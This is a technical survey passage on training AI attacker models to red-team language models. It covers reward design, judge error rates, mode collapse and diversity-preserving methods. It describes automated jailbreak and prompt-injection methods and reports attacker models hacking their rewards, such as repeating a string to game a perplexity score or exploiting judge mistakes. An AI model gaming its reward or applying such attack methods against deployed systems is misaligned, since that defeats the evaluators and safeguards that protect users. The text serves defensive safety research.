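Making y\* more probable doesn't guarantee more harmful replies, since the target can comply in different words, or start to comply and then refuse. Du and colleagues compared their attacker with the same model before training, using GPT-4o as the judge and allowing one try per goal. On one set of goals, training raised the success rate against Mistral-7B from 43.3% to 62.5%. On another set, it lowered the rate against Mistral-7B from 42.2% to 28.6% but raised it against the three other targets.

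### Extra terms for form, topic and length

An attacker rewarded only for eliciting harmful replies can change the subject, write gibberish or stop producing usable output. Testers can penalize these faults in the reward or discard the offending attempts. DialTree, the method of Guo and colleagues, samples several possible messages at every turn and discards any branch that is malformed or that a separate classifier labels off-topic. In a smaller version of the experiment, the full method succeeded on 76% of goals, averaged over three targets. The average fell to 69% without the topic filter, 66% without the format filter and 51% with no filtering.

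Training can destroy the attacker's output format. When an attempt fails and gets a negative advantage, the update lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the markers that separate the attacker's reasoning from its message. Early in DialTree's training, about 60% of attempts had negative advantages, so the attacker unlearned the markers. Within 40 steps, nearly every conversation contained malformed output and the reward had fallen almost to zero. Guo and colleagues fixed this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever an attempt's advantage was negative.

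For fluency, the KL penalty already discourages text that the reference model finds unlikely. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, use the target's probabilities instead, because they want failures that could plausibly come up in the target's own output. Their targets are base models, which continue text and have had no training as assistants. The attacker adds a passage x to a harmless Reddit conversation c, and the target continues with y. The reward is

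R = α · u(y) + ζ · u(x, y) + γ · log p(x | c) / (number of tokens in x),

where u is the probability of unsafe content according to a classifier, Llama Guard 3, and p is the target's distribution. The division by length is important. Each extra token makes a text less probable, so without the division the attacker could raise its reward simply by writing less. Training samples two passages, ranks them by R and makes the better one more probable relative to the other.

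With γ = 0.25 and Llama 3.1 8B as the target, Llama Guard flagged 39.0% of the target's continuations when the trained attacker was used, compared with 2.6% for an untrained attacker and 7.4% for one fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity dataset. The trained attacker's passages had an average log perplexity of 3.67, against 3.07 for the untrained one, which Hardy and colleagues describe as almost no change. But this small per-token difference compounds, so a 20-token passage at the higher figure is e^(20 × 0.6), or about 160,000, times less probable than one at the lower figure.

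Hardy and colleagues then varied γ between 0 and 1. Lower values produced more unsafe continuations but less likely passages. A tester can therefore use a low γ to find out whether the target can fail at all, or a higher one to look for failures that might occur in ordinary use. Among the passages from any one method, the likelier ones succeeded more often, so unlikely wording is not what makes these attacks work. An attacker trained only for success may drift toward unlikely texts simply because there are vastly more of them than likely ones.

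The term u(x, y) scores the attacker's passage together with the target's reply, so an attacker can earn this reward by writing something unsafe itself. Llama Guard flagged 57.1% of the combined texts, so in at least 18% of cases it flagged the combined text but not the reply alone.

### Reward hacking

An attacker hacks its reward when it raises the score without achieving what the score stands for. Nasr and colleagues documented a clear case while attacking StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. The attacker was supposed to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task, but its score depended only on the model's perplexity on that phrase. In this run the attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it, and it soon learned to repeat one string many times.

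Language models tend to continue repetition, so after fifty copies of a string, almost any model is likely to produce another, with or without a defence. The high score was therefore no evidence that the model had obeyed a planted instruction, the behaviour StruQ is meant to prevent. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand for this kind of exploit.

Judges that read the target's replies can have the same problem, and it gets worse when successes are rare. Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 prompts and 100 of them (1%) succeed. The judge flags all 100, but also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. Although it classifies 98% of the prompts correctly, about two thirds of the 298 successes it reports are false, and the reported success rate is about 3%, three times the true rate.

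Training on these scores rewards false successes as much as real ones. The harm depends on which prompts the errors favor. If every failed attempt had the same 2% chance of being scored as a success, a prompt with true success probability p would receive an average reward of p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.98p. Prompts that work better would still receive more reward, so the attacker would still learn to favor them, but more slowly.

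Real judges make mistakes in patterns. Suppose all 198 false flags come from one style of prompt, such as requests for a story, which makes up a tenth of the attacker's output and never truly works. The judge flags about 20% of these prompts, while about 1.1% of the remaining prompts succeed. A story request therefore earns roughly 18 times as much reward on average as any other prompt. If training moves the attacker entirely to story requests, the true success rate falls to zero while the reported rate climbs from 3% to 20%, and the reward graph would look like that of a successful run.

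### How often judges are wrong under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judges' errors on responses to five attacks, using 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, flagged responses as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses. They rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful, even though they used a broad definition that included partial compliance with instructions that would not have worked.

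The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. Three of them had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Changing the score above which a response counts as harmful would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The 48% was for an attack that, like a reinforcement-learning attacker, optimises its prompts against a judge's score.

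Such errors can reverse a comparison between attacks. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and succeeds if the judge flags any response as harmful. On one target it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were really harmful. They also followed several attacks through their optimisation, and human raters did not consistently find the responses more harmful as it progressed.

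Other studies report much better judges. *DoubtProbe* (2026) found an agreement of 0.983 between GPT-4o and the majority of three experts, on 50 randomly chosen responses from each type of attack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a HarmBench judge agreed best with human labels, both with and without defences. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench judge was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to the plain requests.

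Much of this conflict probably comes from the choice of responses. A random sample includes plain refusals, which are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it left out the easy refusals and could not measure how many real failures StrongREJECT missed. Its accuracy figures are therefore too pessimistic for judges in general. But the attacker is rewarded for flagged responses, and when successes are rare, high overall agreement is weak evidence that a judge is accurate on them. The judge in the example with 10,000 prompts was also right 98% of the time. None of the five attacks trained a language model to write prompts, so the evidence about trained attackers is indirect.

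### Rewarding disagreement with the judge

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal-Aware Red Teaming*, make the conflict between target and judge the goal of training. They call it the refusal gap. The judge gives each prompt an unsafety score s between 0 and 1, with a threshold τ, and the attacker's main reward is

- λ₁ · (1 − s) if the target refuses a prompt that the judge considers safe (s < τ);
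- λ₂ · s if the target does not refuse a prompt that the judge considers unsafe (s > τ);
- 0 if they agree.

The weights balance the two kinds of disagreement. Each weight is the batch size divided by the number of cases of that kind in the batch. In a batch of 100 prompts with 5 needless refusals and 20 missing refusals, λ₁ is 20 and λ₂ is 5. Further terms reward variety in wording and topic.

The team detects refusals from the target's hidden states, either by measuring how far they point in a direction associated with refusing or by applying a small trained classifier. Both methods require white-box access. Searching the target's replies for stock apologies would require only text, but it misses refusals in unfamiliar wording.

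A disagreement between the judge and the target doesn't show which is wrong. If the judge flags a harmless prompt and the target answers it, the attacker gets the same reward as for a real failure. The team's comparison of judges suggests that this could happen often. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the judges' F1 scores for recognising what should be refused ranged from 80% for the original Llama Guard to 96% for WildGuard. The method can therefore find errors in both the judge and the target, but somebody has to sort the cases before counting any as failures of the target. The authors list their dependence on the judge as a limitation and suggest using several judges or adding human review.

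### Checking the score

A second judge, kept out of training, can expose an attacker that has learned only to exploit the mistakes of the judge used in training. Guo and colleagues trained DialTree on a small classifier's scores but measured its success with GPT-4o, counting only replies that scored 5 out of 5. DialTree succeeded on 81.5% of goals, averaged over 12 targets, with one conversation per goal. It would not have reached that rate by exploiting the classifier alone. Three experts also rated 132 replies, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 74.7% by Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement.

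The judge used to test an attacker should be substantially different from the one used to reward it. Padmakumar and colleagues tested their attacker on new goals with detectors not used in training, taken from the vulnerability scanner garak. For the training goals, they used a larger language model with the rubrics from training, so an error in a rubric could affect both the reward and the test. Even unrelated judges can make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on the responses that the other three had all got wrong, so requiring several judges to agree would not have removed those errors.

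A comparison between attackers can depend on the judge, as with the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Du and colleagues trained one attacker against Llama 2 and another against Llama 3, then sent their prompts to GPT-4o. With one try per goal, the attackers' success rates were almost equal under a keyword judge, at 41.4% and 38.5%, but were 25.0% and 13.5% with GPT-4o as the judge.

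Human review of a random sample of flagged responses can show the tester that the reported failure rate is too high and help correct it. If a reviewer reads 50 of the 298 flagged responses and finds 17 real failures, an estimated 34% of the flagged responses are real failures, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Multiplying the reported rate of 3.0% by 0.34 gives 1.0%, which is the true rate in that example. The sample should come from the trained attacker's latest prompts, because training changes which of the judge's errors matter. The tester also needs a separate sample of unflagged responses to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

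When the outcome is an action, a program can often verify it directly. However, Nasr and colleagues found cases where AgentDojo's automatic check was wrong during a human red-teaming competition, and they had people rule on appeals. A program can also confirm that something happened without showing why it happened. In the StruQ case, a check for the chosen phrase would have passed any reply containing it, even if the model had only repeated the phrase.

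## The distribution a trained attacker represents

Once the tester freezes the trained attacker's weights, the attacker defines a fixed probability distribution over prompts. Each new prompt is an independent draw from that distribution and takes only one run of the attacker. Checking whether the prompt works takes an additional query and a judgement. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) calls this amortising the search, because the tester does the search once, during training, instead of repeating it for every new goal.

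If 400 of 1,000 prompts drawn independently from the trained attacker succeed, its estimated success rate is 40% per prompt, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This calculation doesn't work for prompts from the training run, because the attacker changed between batches. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) score every prompt their attackers wrote during training, so their figures describe the whole search rather than the finished attacker. The margin of error is also too small if the attacker writes several prompts for each goal, since prompts for an easy goal tend to succeed together. Tava handles this by resampling whole goals, each with all eight of its prompts.

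The tester can also group the successful prompts by subject or by trick and estimate how large each group is. A pattern that makes up 1% of the attacker's output has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 draws. The group sizes describe the attacker's distribution, so their meaning depends on which distribution training produces.

### The ideal distribution under a KL penalty

The training objective has an exact solution. Write R(x) for the average reward of prompt x over the target's possible responses. The objective is then

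J(π) = Σ_x π(x) R(x) − β Σ_x π(x) log(π(x) / π_ref(x)).

Now define the distribution

π\*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_x π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(x) = β log Z + β log(π\*(x) / π_ref(x)). Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the single best policy. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret π\* as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(x)/β) serves as the evidence, and training approximates the posterior.

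With a yes-or-no reward and a target that always answers a given prompt the same way, R(x) is either 1 or 0. Successful prompts get multiplied by exp(1/β) and failed ones by 1, before Z rescales them all. If a share s of the reference model's prompts succeed, the odds of success under π\* are therefore

exp(1/β) × s / (1 − s).

Suppose s is 3.7%, the rate that Perez and colleagues measured for their zero-shot questions. The odds of success are then 0.037 / 0.963, or about 0.038. Setting β = 0.25 multiplies these odds by e⁴, or about 54.6, which gives 2.10. That is a success rate of 2.10 / 3.10, or about 68%.

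| β | Odds multiplied by | Ideal success rate, per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

The success rate a given β produces depends on how often the reference model already succeeds. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates that a 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He suggests choosing the success rate first and calculating β from it.

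As β approaches 0, the probability of unsuccessful prompts falls to 0 and π\* becomes the reference model restricted to its successful prompts. These prompts keep their relative proportions, and in the example each becomes 1 / 0.037, or 27, times as probable as before. The result is p(x | failure), the distribution of reference-model prompts that make the target model fail, which a tester could also sample by filtering the reference model's output. Dymetman points out that when β is exactly 0, the objective no longer favors these proportions, and every policy that always succeeds is equally good.

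Targets usually sample their responses, so R(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the exponential magnifies small differences. Suppose the reference model writes two prompts equally often, and one works 90% of the time and the other 80%. In the population of failures, the more reliable prompt is 1.125 times as common as the other. Under π\*, it is 1.5 times as common with β = 0.25 and about 22,000 times as common with β = 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that with a weak penalty the objective itself specifies a narrow distribution, so even perfect optimisation would lose variety.

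A logarithmic reward avoids this distortion. If R(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x makes the target fail, and β is 1, then π\*(x) is proportional to π_ref(x) × P(failure | x), which is again the population of failures. Li and colleagues use such a reward to make a target produce a chosen string, and show that the ideal attacker with these settings samples from the true posterior over prompts. Their reward requires the target's output probabilities. A tester who sees only the target's text would have to estimate P(failure | x) by sending each prompt many times.

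GX-Chen and colleagues note that two outputs with the same reward have the same relative probabilities in the ideal attacker as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model puts a request into a story 1,000 times as often as into a piece of code, and both earn the same reward, the ideal attacker also writes 1,000 stories for each piece of code.

### Why training misses the ideal

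The attacker moves toward π\* in small steps, each using only prompts that the current attacker wrote. Hong and colleagues argue that early discoveries therefore reinforce themselves, as they did in Yin and colleagues' GRPO runs, and that neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages the attacker to search for others.

Finite batches make this worse. Suppose some trick accounts for 0.1% of the attacker's prompts. About a fifth of batches of 1,536 prompts, the size Tava used, will contain no example of it. If training shifts probability to other prompts and the trick's share drops to 0.01%, about 86% of batches will lack it, and updates from those batches can't reinforce it however well it works.

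Common successes would also gain on rare ones if batches were infinitely large. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner that chooses among outcomes and has a separate adjustable weight for each. If outcomes i and j have probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j, training changes their ratio at the rate

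d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Suppose the attacker writes prompt A 20% of the time and prompt B 10% of the time, both always work, and all its other prompts fail. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.7. The logarithm of their ratio grows at 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.07 per unit of training time, so the attacker increasingly favors A even though B works just as well. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. In a real run, though, the drift slows as the success rate nears 100%, because the advantages shrink toward zero, and a KL penalty counteracts it. The equation therefore predicts the direction of the drift better than its size.

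Many attackers train with a penalty for departing from the reference model that is too weak to do much against the loss of variety. Tava used a weight of 0.005, which in the formula for π\* would multiply the odds of success by e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised GRPO with yes-or-no rewards and proves that its success rate converges to a fixed point above the reference model's, but the proof doesn't cover variety. Perez and colleagues' results showed that a stronger penalty preserves more variety but makes the attacker less effective. Hong and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty made their attackers much less effective, since the reference model may be poor at red teaming.

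A weak penalty can also lead to collapse when the attacker can't represent the full distribution of successful prompts. A language model can easily learn to write one text by giving nearly all the probability at each position to one token. Writing every successful prompt in the right proportion requires coordinated choices across the whole text, which some models can't make. Dymetman shows that when β is small, a slight gain in success outweighs any loss of variety, so the best policy the model can represent may repeat a single prompt.

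Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols drawn from an alphabet of three. A sequence succeeds if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27. The model had to choose the last symbol based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence made up 97%. The ideal distribution gives about 49% to the six successful sequences that don't repeat one symbol throughout, which the model had nearly stopped producing. Real attackers are far less restricted, and Dymetman offers the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about them.

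Real attackers can collapse almost completely. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker using REINFORCE, the simplest version of the score-function method, with a KL penalty. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, 98.45% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, but they were nearly identical. Li and colleagues trained attackers on pairs of better and worse prompts, and in some runs the attackers learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the desired text.

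### Measuring mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when an attacker concentrates on a few successful patterns and neglects others that also work. An attacker's prompts can become less varied without mode collapse. If 96.3% of the reference model's prompts fail, the tester wants the attacker to stop writing them, and the prompts that remain may well resemble each other more. A test for mode collapse should therefore compare the attacker's prompts with the reference model's successful prompts, not with all of its prompts.

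The KL divergence can separate the two effects. For an attacker that always succeeds,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −log s + KL(π ‖ π\*),

where π\* is now the reference model restricted to its successes. The term −log s is the smallest divergence that allows perfect success, by Dymetman's formulas, and is 3.3 when s is 3.7%. Anything above that is distance from the ideal. Suppose the attacker writes only one prompt, which the reference model would write once in a billion tries. Its divergence is log 10⁹, or 20.7, so the excess is 17.4. The calculation requires a good estimate of s. It also penalises an attacker for writing more of the failures that the reference model rarely finds, which a tester might welcome.

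Most studies instead measure how much the prompts in a sample differ from one another. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the prompts share, and Hong and colleagues average it over sequences of two to five words. Self-BLEU detects copying but misses paraphrase, so an attacker that rewords the same trick a hundred times can look varied. The score also rises with the number of prompts, because each prompt has more others to match. Scores from samples of different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

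Embedding distance is meant to measure difference in meaning. An encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the tester averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) over all pairs. This average doesn't show how the prompts are arranged. If a sample consists of 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of another, with a distance of 0.8 between the two, the average is about 0.40. A hundred different prompts, each at a distance of 0.40 from every other, get the same score. Hong and colleagues make the similar point that a few dissimilar prompts are diverse but may cover very little of what makes the target fail.

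A prompt's subject also affects its vector, so an attacker that pastes 26 different goals into one template seems more varied than it is. Tava avoids this by comparing only prompts for the same goal. Length also affects the distance between prompts. Before any training, the average distance in Tava's samples was between 0.24 and 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third.

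Coverage of goals is the share of goals for which at least one prompt works. It is easy to interpret, but one template that works for every goal gives full coverage. Randomness in the choice of tokens is an even weaker guide to how varied the attacks are. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a training method that kept this randomness stable, and the attacker's dominant strategy didn't change. All these measures use only prompts the attacker wrote, so they cannot include the kinds of failure it never found.

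### Variety and success over 24 updates

Tava tried to reproduce Bullwinkel and colleagues' report that GRPO attackers settle on a few framings, and tracked the narrowing through training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds of two attacker updates and one target update, so each attacker received 24 updates. After each one, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 goals kept out of training. Tava sent these prompts to the original target, not the one that had been learning to refuse, so any rise in success came from the attacker alone.

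For each goal b, let d_b be the average embedding distance between the attacker's valid prompts. Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, is

Σ_b d_b(trained attacker) / Σ_b d_b(untrained attacker).

A retention of 1 means the average spread is unchanged, and 0.75 means a quarter of it is gone. Before training began, Tava set a criterion for loss of diversity. The whole 95% interval for retention had to lie below 0.75, and first-try success had to rise by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all prompts also had to be valid, and the target could not have become much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

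| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 95% interval after round 12 | 0.57–0.70 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Retention after round 12, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals achieved on the first try, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
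| Goals achieved on the first try, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Most common strategy's share of successes, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three runs first met the criterion after round 12. Retention fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, while first-try success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Earlier, retention in run 1 had jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it had reached 1.66 after the second update. A tester who checked only early in training would have concluded that reinforcement learning increases variety.

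Goal coverage did not reveal that the prompts were becoming more alike. By the last update, every run achieved all 26 goals within eight tries, but the share of near-duplicates (pairs of prompts for the same goal with a cosine similarity above 0.95) had risen from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

The attackers also changed their strategies. Tava assigned each successful prompt to the closest of seven short descriptions. Requests for the content in another form, such as a summary or code, fell from 53% of successes in the first three updates to 16% in the last three, while fictional or hypothetical framings rose from 14% to 63%. But the runs ended with quite different mixes of strategies. Run 1 had 79% of its successes in one family, while run 3 had most of its successes spread across four, even though their retention was the same to two decimal places. Embedding distance evidently did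 not capture a difference that a developer would care about, unless the automatic labels, which nobody checked by hand, are wrong.

Part of the measured loss of variety comes from prompt length. The prompts grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer prompts tend to lie closer together. Comparing prompts of similar length raises retention to about 0.70. All three length-matched intervals extend above 0.75 but stay below 1, so the evidence for some loss of variety is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of more than a quarter.

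The decision to stop also weakens the result. Tava cites the budget as the reason, but made the decision after the measurements at update 22, when the intervals of all three runs lay below 0.75. Retention could change a lot between checks, and in run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Stopping when the measurements meet a threshold makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The planned tests on other goals also never took place.

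The experiment also had no comparison run with a fixed target or a different algorithm, so it cannot show whether GRPO, the changing target or some other part of the procedure caused the narrowing. Success and retention had rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91, but each was correlated about as strongly with the number of updates. The baseline includes every prompt the untrained attacker wrote, so some of the lost spread may have consisted of prompts that never worked. Only 20 of the attacker's 624 prompts across the three runs succeeded, too few to estimate how varied the successful ones were.

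### Attack success is not user risk

An attacker's success rate is not a failure rate for users, because training changed which prompts get sent. Importance weighting can in principle undo this change. It counts each of the attacker's prompts in proportion to how much more or less often users would write it:

user failure rate = E[f(x) × p_user(x) / π(x)], with x drawn from π,

where f(x) is 1 if the target fails and 0 otherwise, and p_user is the distribution of users' prompts.

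The correction works well when the two distributions are close and the tester knows both. In the example with β = 0.25, the ideal attacker succeeds 68% of the time. Each successful prompt has a weight of Z / e⁴, or 0.055, relative to the reference model, and multiplying 0.677 by 0.055 gives the reference model's success rate of 3.7%. A tester can calculate these weights for a real attacker because the probability of any prompt can be computed under both the attacker and the reference model. To calculate weights relative to users' prompts, the tester would first have to build a model of what users type, for example from logs.

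Suppose, then, that prompts come in three kinds:

| Kind of prompt | Share of users' prompts | Share of attacker's prompts | Failure rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.1% | 80% | 50% |
| Code requests | 1% | 0.001% | 20% |
| Everything else | 98.9% | about 20% | 0% |

The attacker's success rate is 40%, almost all of it from stories. The true failure rate for users is 0.25%, with 0.05% from stories and 0.2% from code requests. In a sample of 1,000 attacker prompts, about 400 stories make the target fail. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.8, or 0.00125, so the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.00125 / 1,000 = 0.05%. The weighting gives the right figure for stories but misses the code requests, which cause four fifths of users' failures.

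The attacker still writes code requests, but only once in 100,000 prompts, and each has a weight of 0.01 / 0.00001 = 1,000. If 1,000 testers each drew 1,000 prompts, about 998 of them would see no failed code request and would report a failure rate of roughly 0.05%. The other two would see one and report about 100%. The estimates average to the correct 0.25%, but no single tester's estimate is close to it. If the attacker had stopped writing code requests altogether, even the average would be wrong. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is calculated from the same sample in which the code requests are missing.

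A tester can limit the problem by taking a tenth of the prompts from real users and the rest from the attacker, and using the mixture's probabilities in the weights. No weight can then exceed 10. Code requests would make up about 0.1% of the mixture, so a sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten of them, and the tester would expect two of those to fail.

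## Training methods that keep the prompts varied

Researchers have tried several ways to make an attacker keep producing new kinds of prompt after it finds one that works. These include rewarding novelty, setting a new goal for every prompt, training the attacker to match a whole distribution of prompts, and changing the target between rounds.

### Rewards for novelty

Most later teams compare their methods with the curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues. They borrowed the idea from an older line of reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their attacker maximises the average of

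r(y) − β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁ B_word(x) + λ₂ B_meaning(x).

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The third, the entropy bonus, is large when the attacker writes a prompt it considers improbable, so it rewards the attacker for spreading its probability. Together with the KL penalty, it changes the ideal distribution to one proportional to

π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ_E)) × exp(R(x)/(β+λ_E)).

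The exponent on π_ref flattens the reference model's distribution over prompts. Suppose the reference model writes one prompt 1,000 times as often as another, and both work equally well. When λ_E equals β, the ideal attacker writes the first only √1,000, or about 32, times as often as the second. But the bonus does not depend on which prompts the attacker has already tried.

The two B terms do. They compare each new prompt with X, the set of all prompts the attacker has written so far in training:

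B_word(x) = −Σ_n SelfBLEU_X(x, n)

B_meaning(x) = −Σ_{x′ in X} cos(φ(x), φ(x′)).

Here n runs over several lengths of word sequence, and φ is a sentence encoder. As the attacker repeats a pattern, X fills up with similar prompts and the total reward for that pattern falls.

The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. Against another GPT-2 that continued film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied by both measures. Against two instruction-following models, it also succeeded more often. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding distance and left Self-BLEU unchanged, while the word-overlap term alone improved both. All three terms together gave the most variety, more than raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0.

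The best-known result is less secure. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat, but the four examples in the paper's main text are harmless questions, and the replies are strange rather than offensive. In one, the target tells the user that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of toxicity. Searching for new kinds of successful prompts will also turn up new kinds of classifier errors. Lee and colleagues later trained the same kind of attacker against the same target with Llama Guard as the judge, and none of its prompts scored above 0.2.

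The weights λ also need tuning, since a large novelty bonus can outweigh the reward for success. Novelty is measured against the whole training history, so an attacker can earn the bonus by switching from one narrow pattern to another and still produce little variety at the end of training. Testers should therefore keep the training log as well as the attacker's final model weights.

### A separate goal for every prompt

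Variety can also come from giving the attacker many different goals, which an ordinary language model can easily list even if its own attacks rarely work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, used language models to produce thousands of goals, each with its own criterion for success. For example, one goal for a prompt injection is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and its criterion is that the reply "urges daily exercise". The attacker receives the goal and a plain example request. A language model then judges whether the target's reply meets the criterion, and its probability of answering "yes" is the reward, which the team calls a rule-based reward.

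An attacker with a thousand goals can still use one trick for all of them. In the multi-step version, the attacker therefore makes five attempts at each goal during training. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt on it earns a reward for doing something different. To compare tactics rather than subjects, the team finds the directions in embedding space that the goals in a batch span, and subtracts the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them. With φ_style for what remains, the reward for attempt T is

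R_div = 1 − max over earlier t of cos(φ_style(x_t), φ_style(x_T)).

Because of the maximum, an attacker that copies its second attempt can't make up for it by differing from its first. The total reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_div × R_length.

R_example applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to the example request. R_length discourages padding, which is an easy way to make prompts look different. If the reward terms are added, as in Hong's method, a useless prompt can still earn a novelty bonus. Multiplying the terms instead gives a prompt no reward if its success score is zero.

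The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's Moderation API was used to classify jailbreaks as successful or not. The figures are averages over ten attempts per goal and, except for the untrained attacker, three runs.

| Attacker | Success, per prompt | Embedding distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
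| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The prompts became more varied, but the goals contributed little to that variety. When Beutel and colleagues scored the same attacks by the assigned criteria, the multi-step attackers succeeded on only 3% of prompts and the single-attempt attacker on 15%. The success reward for jailbreaks was the average of the rule-based score and the moderation score, so an attacker could ignore its goal and still earn half the reward. They observed that the attackers often did this.

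The prompt-injection experiment is better evidence for separate goals, because success depended only on the criterion. The attackers were trained on text planted in web pages and tested on text planted in function-call results, with 1,102 new goals. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the single-attempt attacker 32%, and the multi-step attackers 42% without the style restriction and 35% with it. Embedding distance fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20–0.21. The style reward raised style distance from 0.50 to 0.62 but somewhat reduced success.

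### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest reward. A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, instead learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues trained attackers this way, using the reward

R(x) = exp((1/β) × E[log q(x, y)]) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where q is the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, and the average is over several replies to the same prompt. The training loss for a prompt is

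(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where Z is a number learned along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the desired distribution. When a prompt has more probability than that, the update lowers it, even if the prompt works every time.

Training with a KL penalty ideally leads to a very similar result, but in practice the squared loss can be applied to any prompt, not only those from the current attacker. Lee and colleagues therefore trained on a mix of fresh samples, samples drawn at other temperatures, and old prompts from a buffer. This can keep a rare trick in the training data after the attacker stops using it.

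The temperature β controls how peaked the distribution is. If two prompts are equally natural and the judge scores their replies 0.9 and 0.45, the attacker should write the first prompt twice as often as the second when β = 1. The ratio rises to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when β = 0.1, and to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, when β = 0.01. The team tried eleven values from 0.01 to 1 and found that the GFlowNet alone lost either much of its variety or much of its success.

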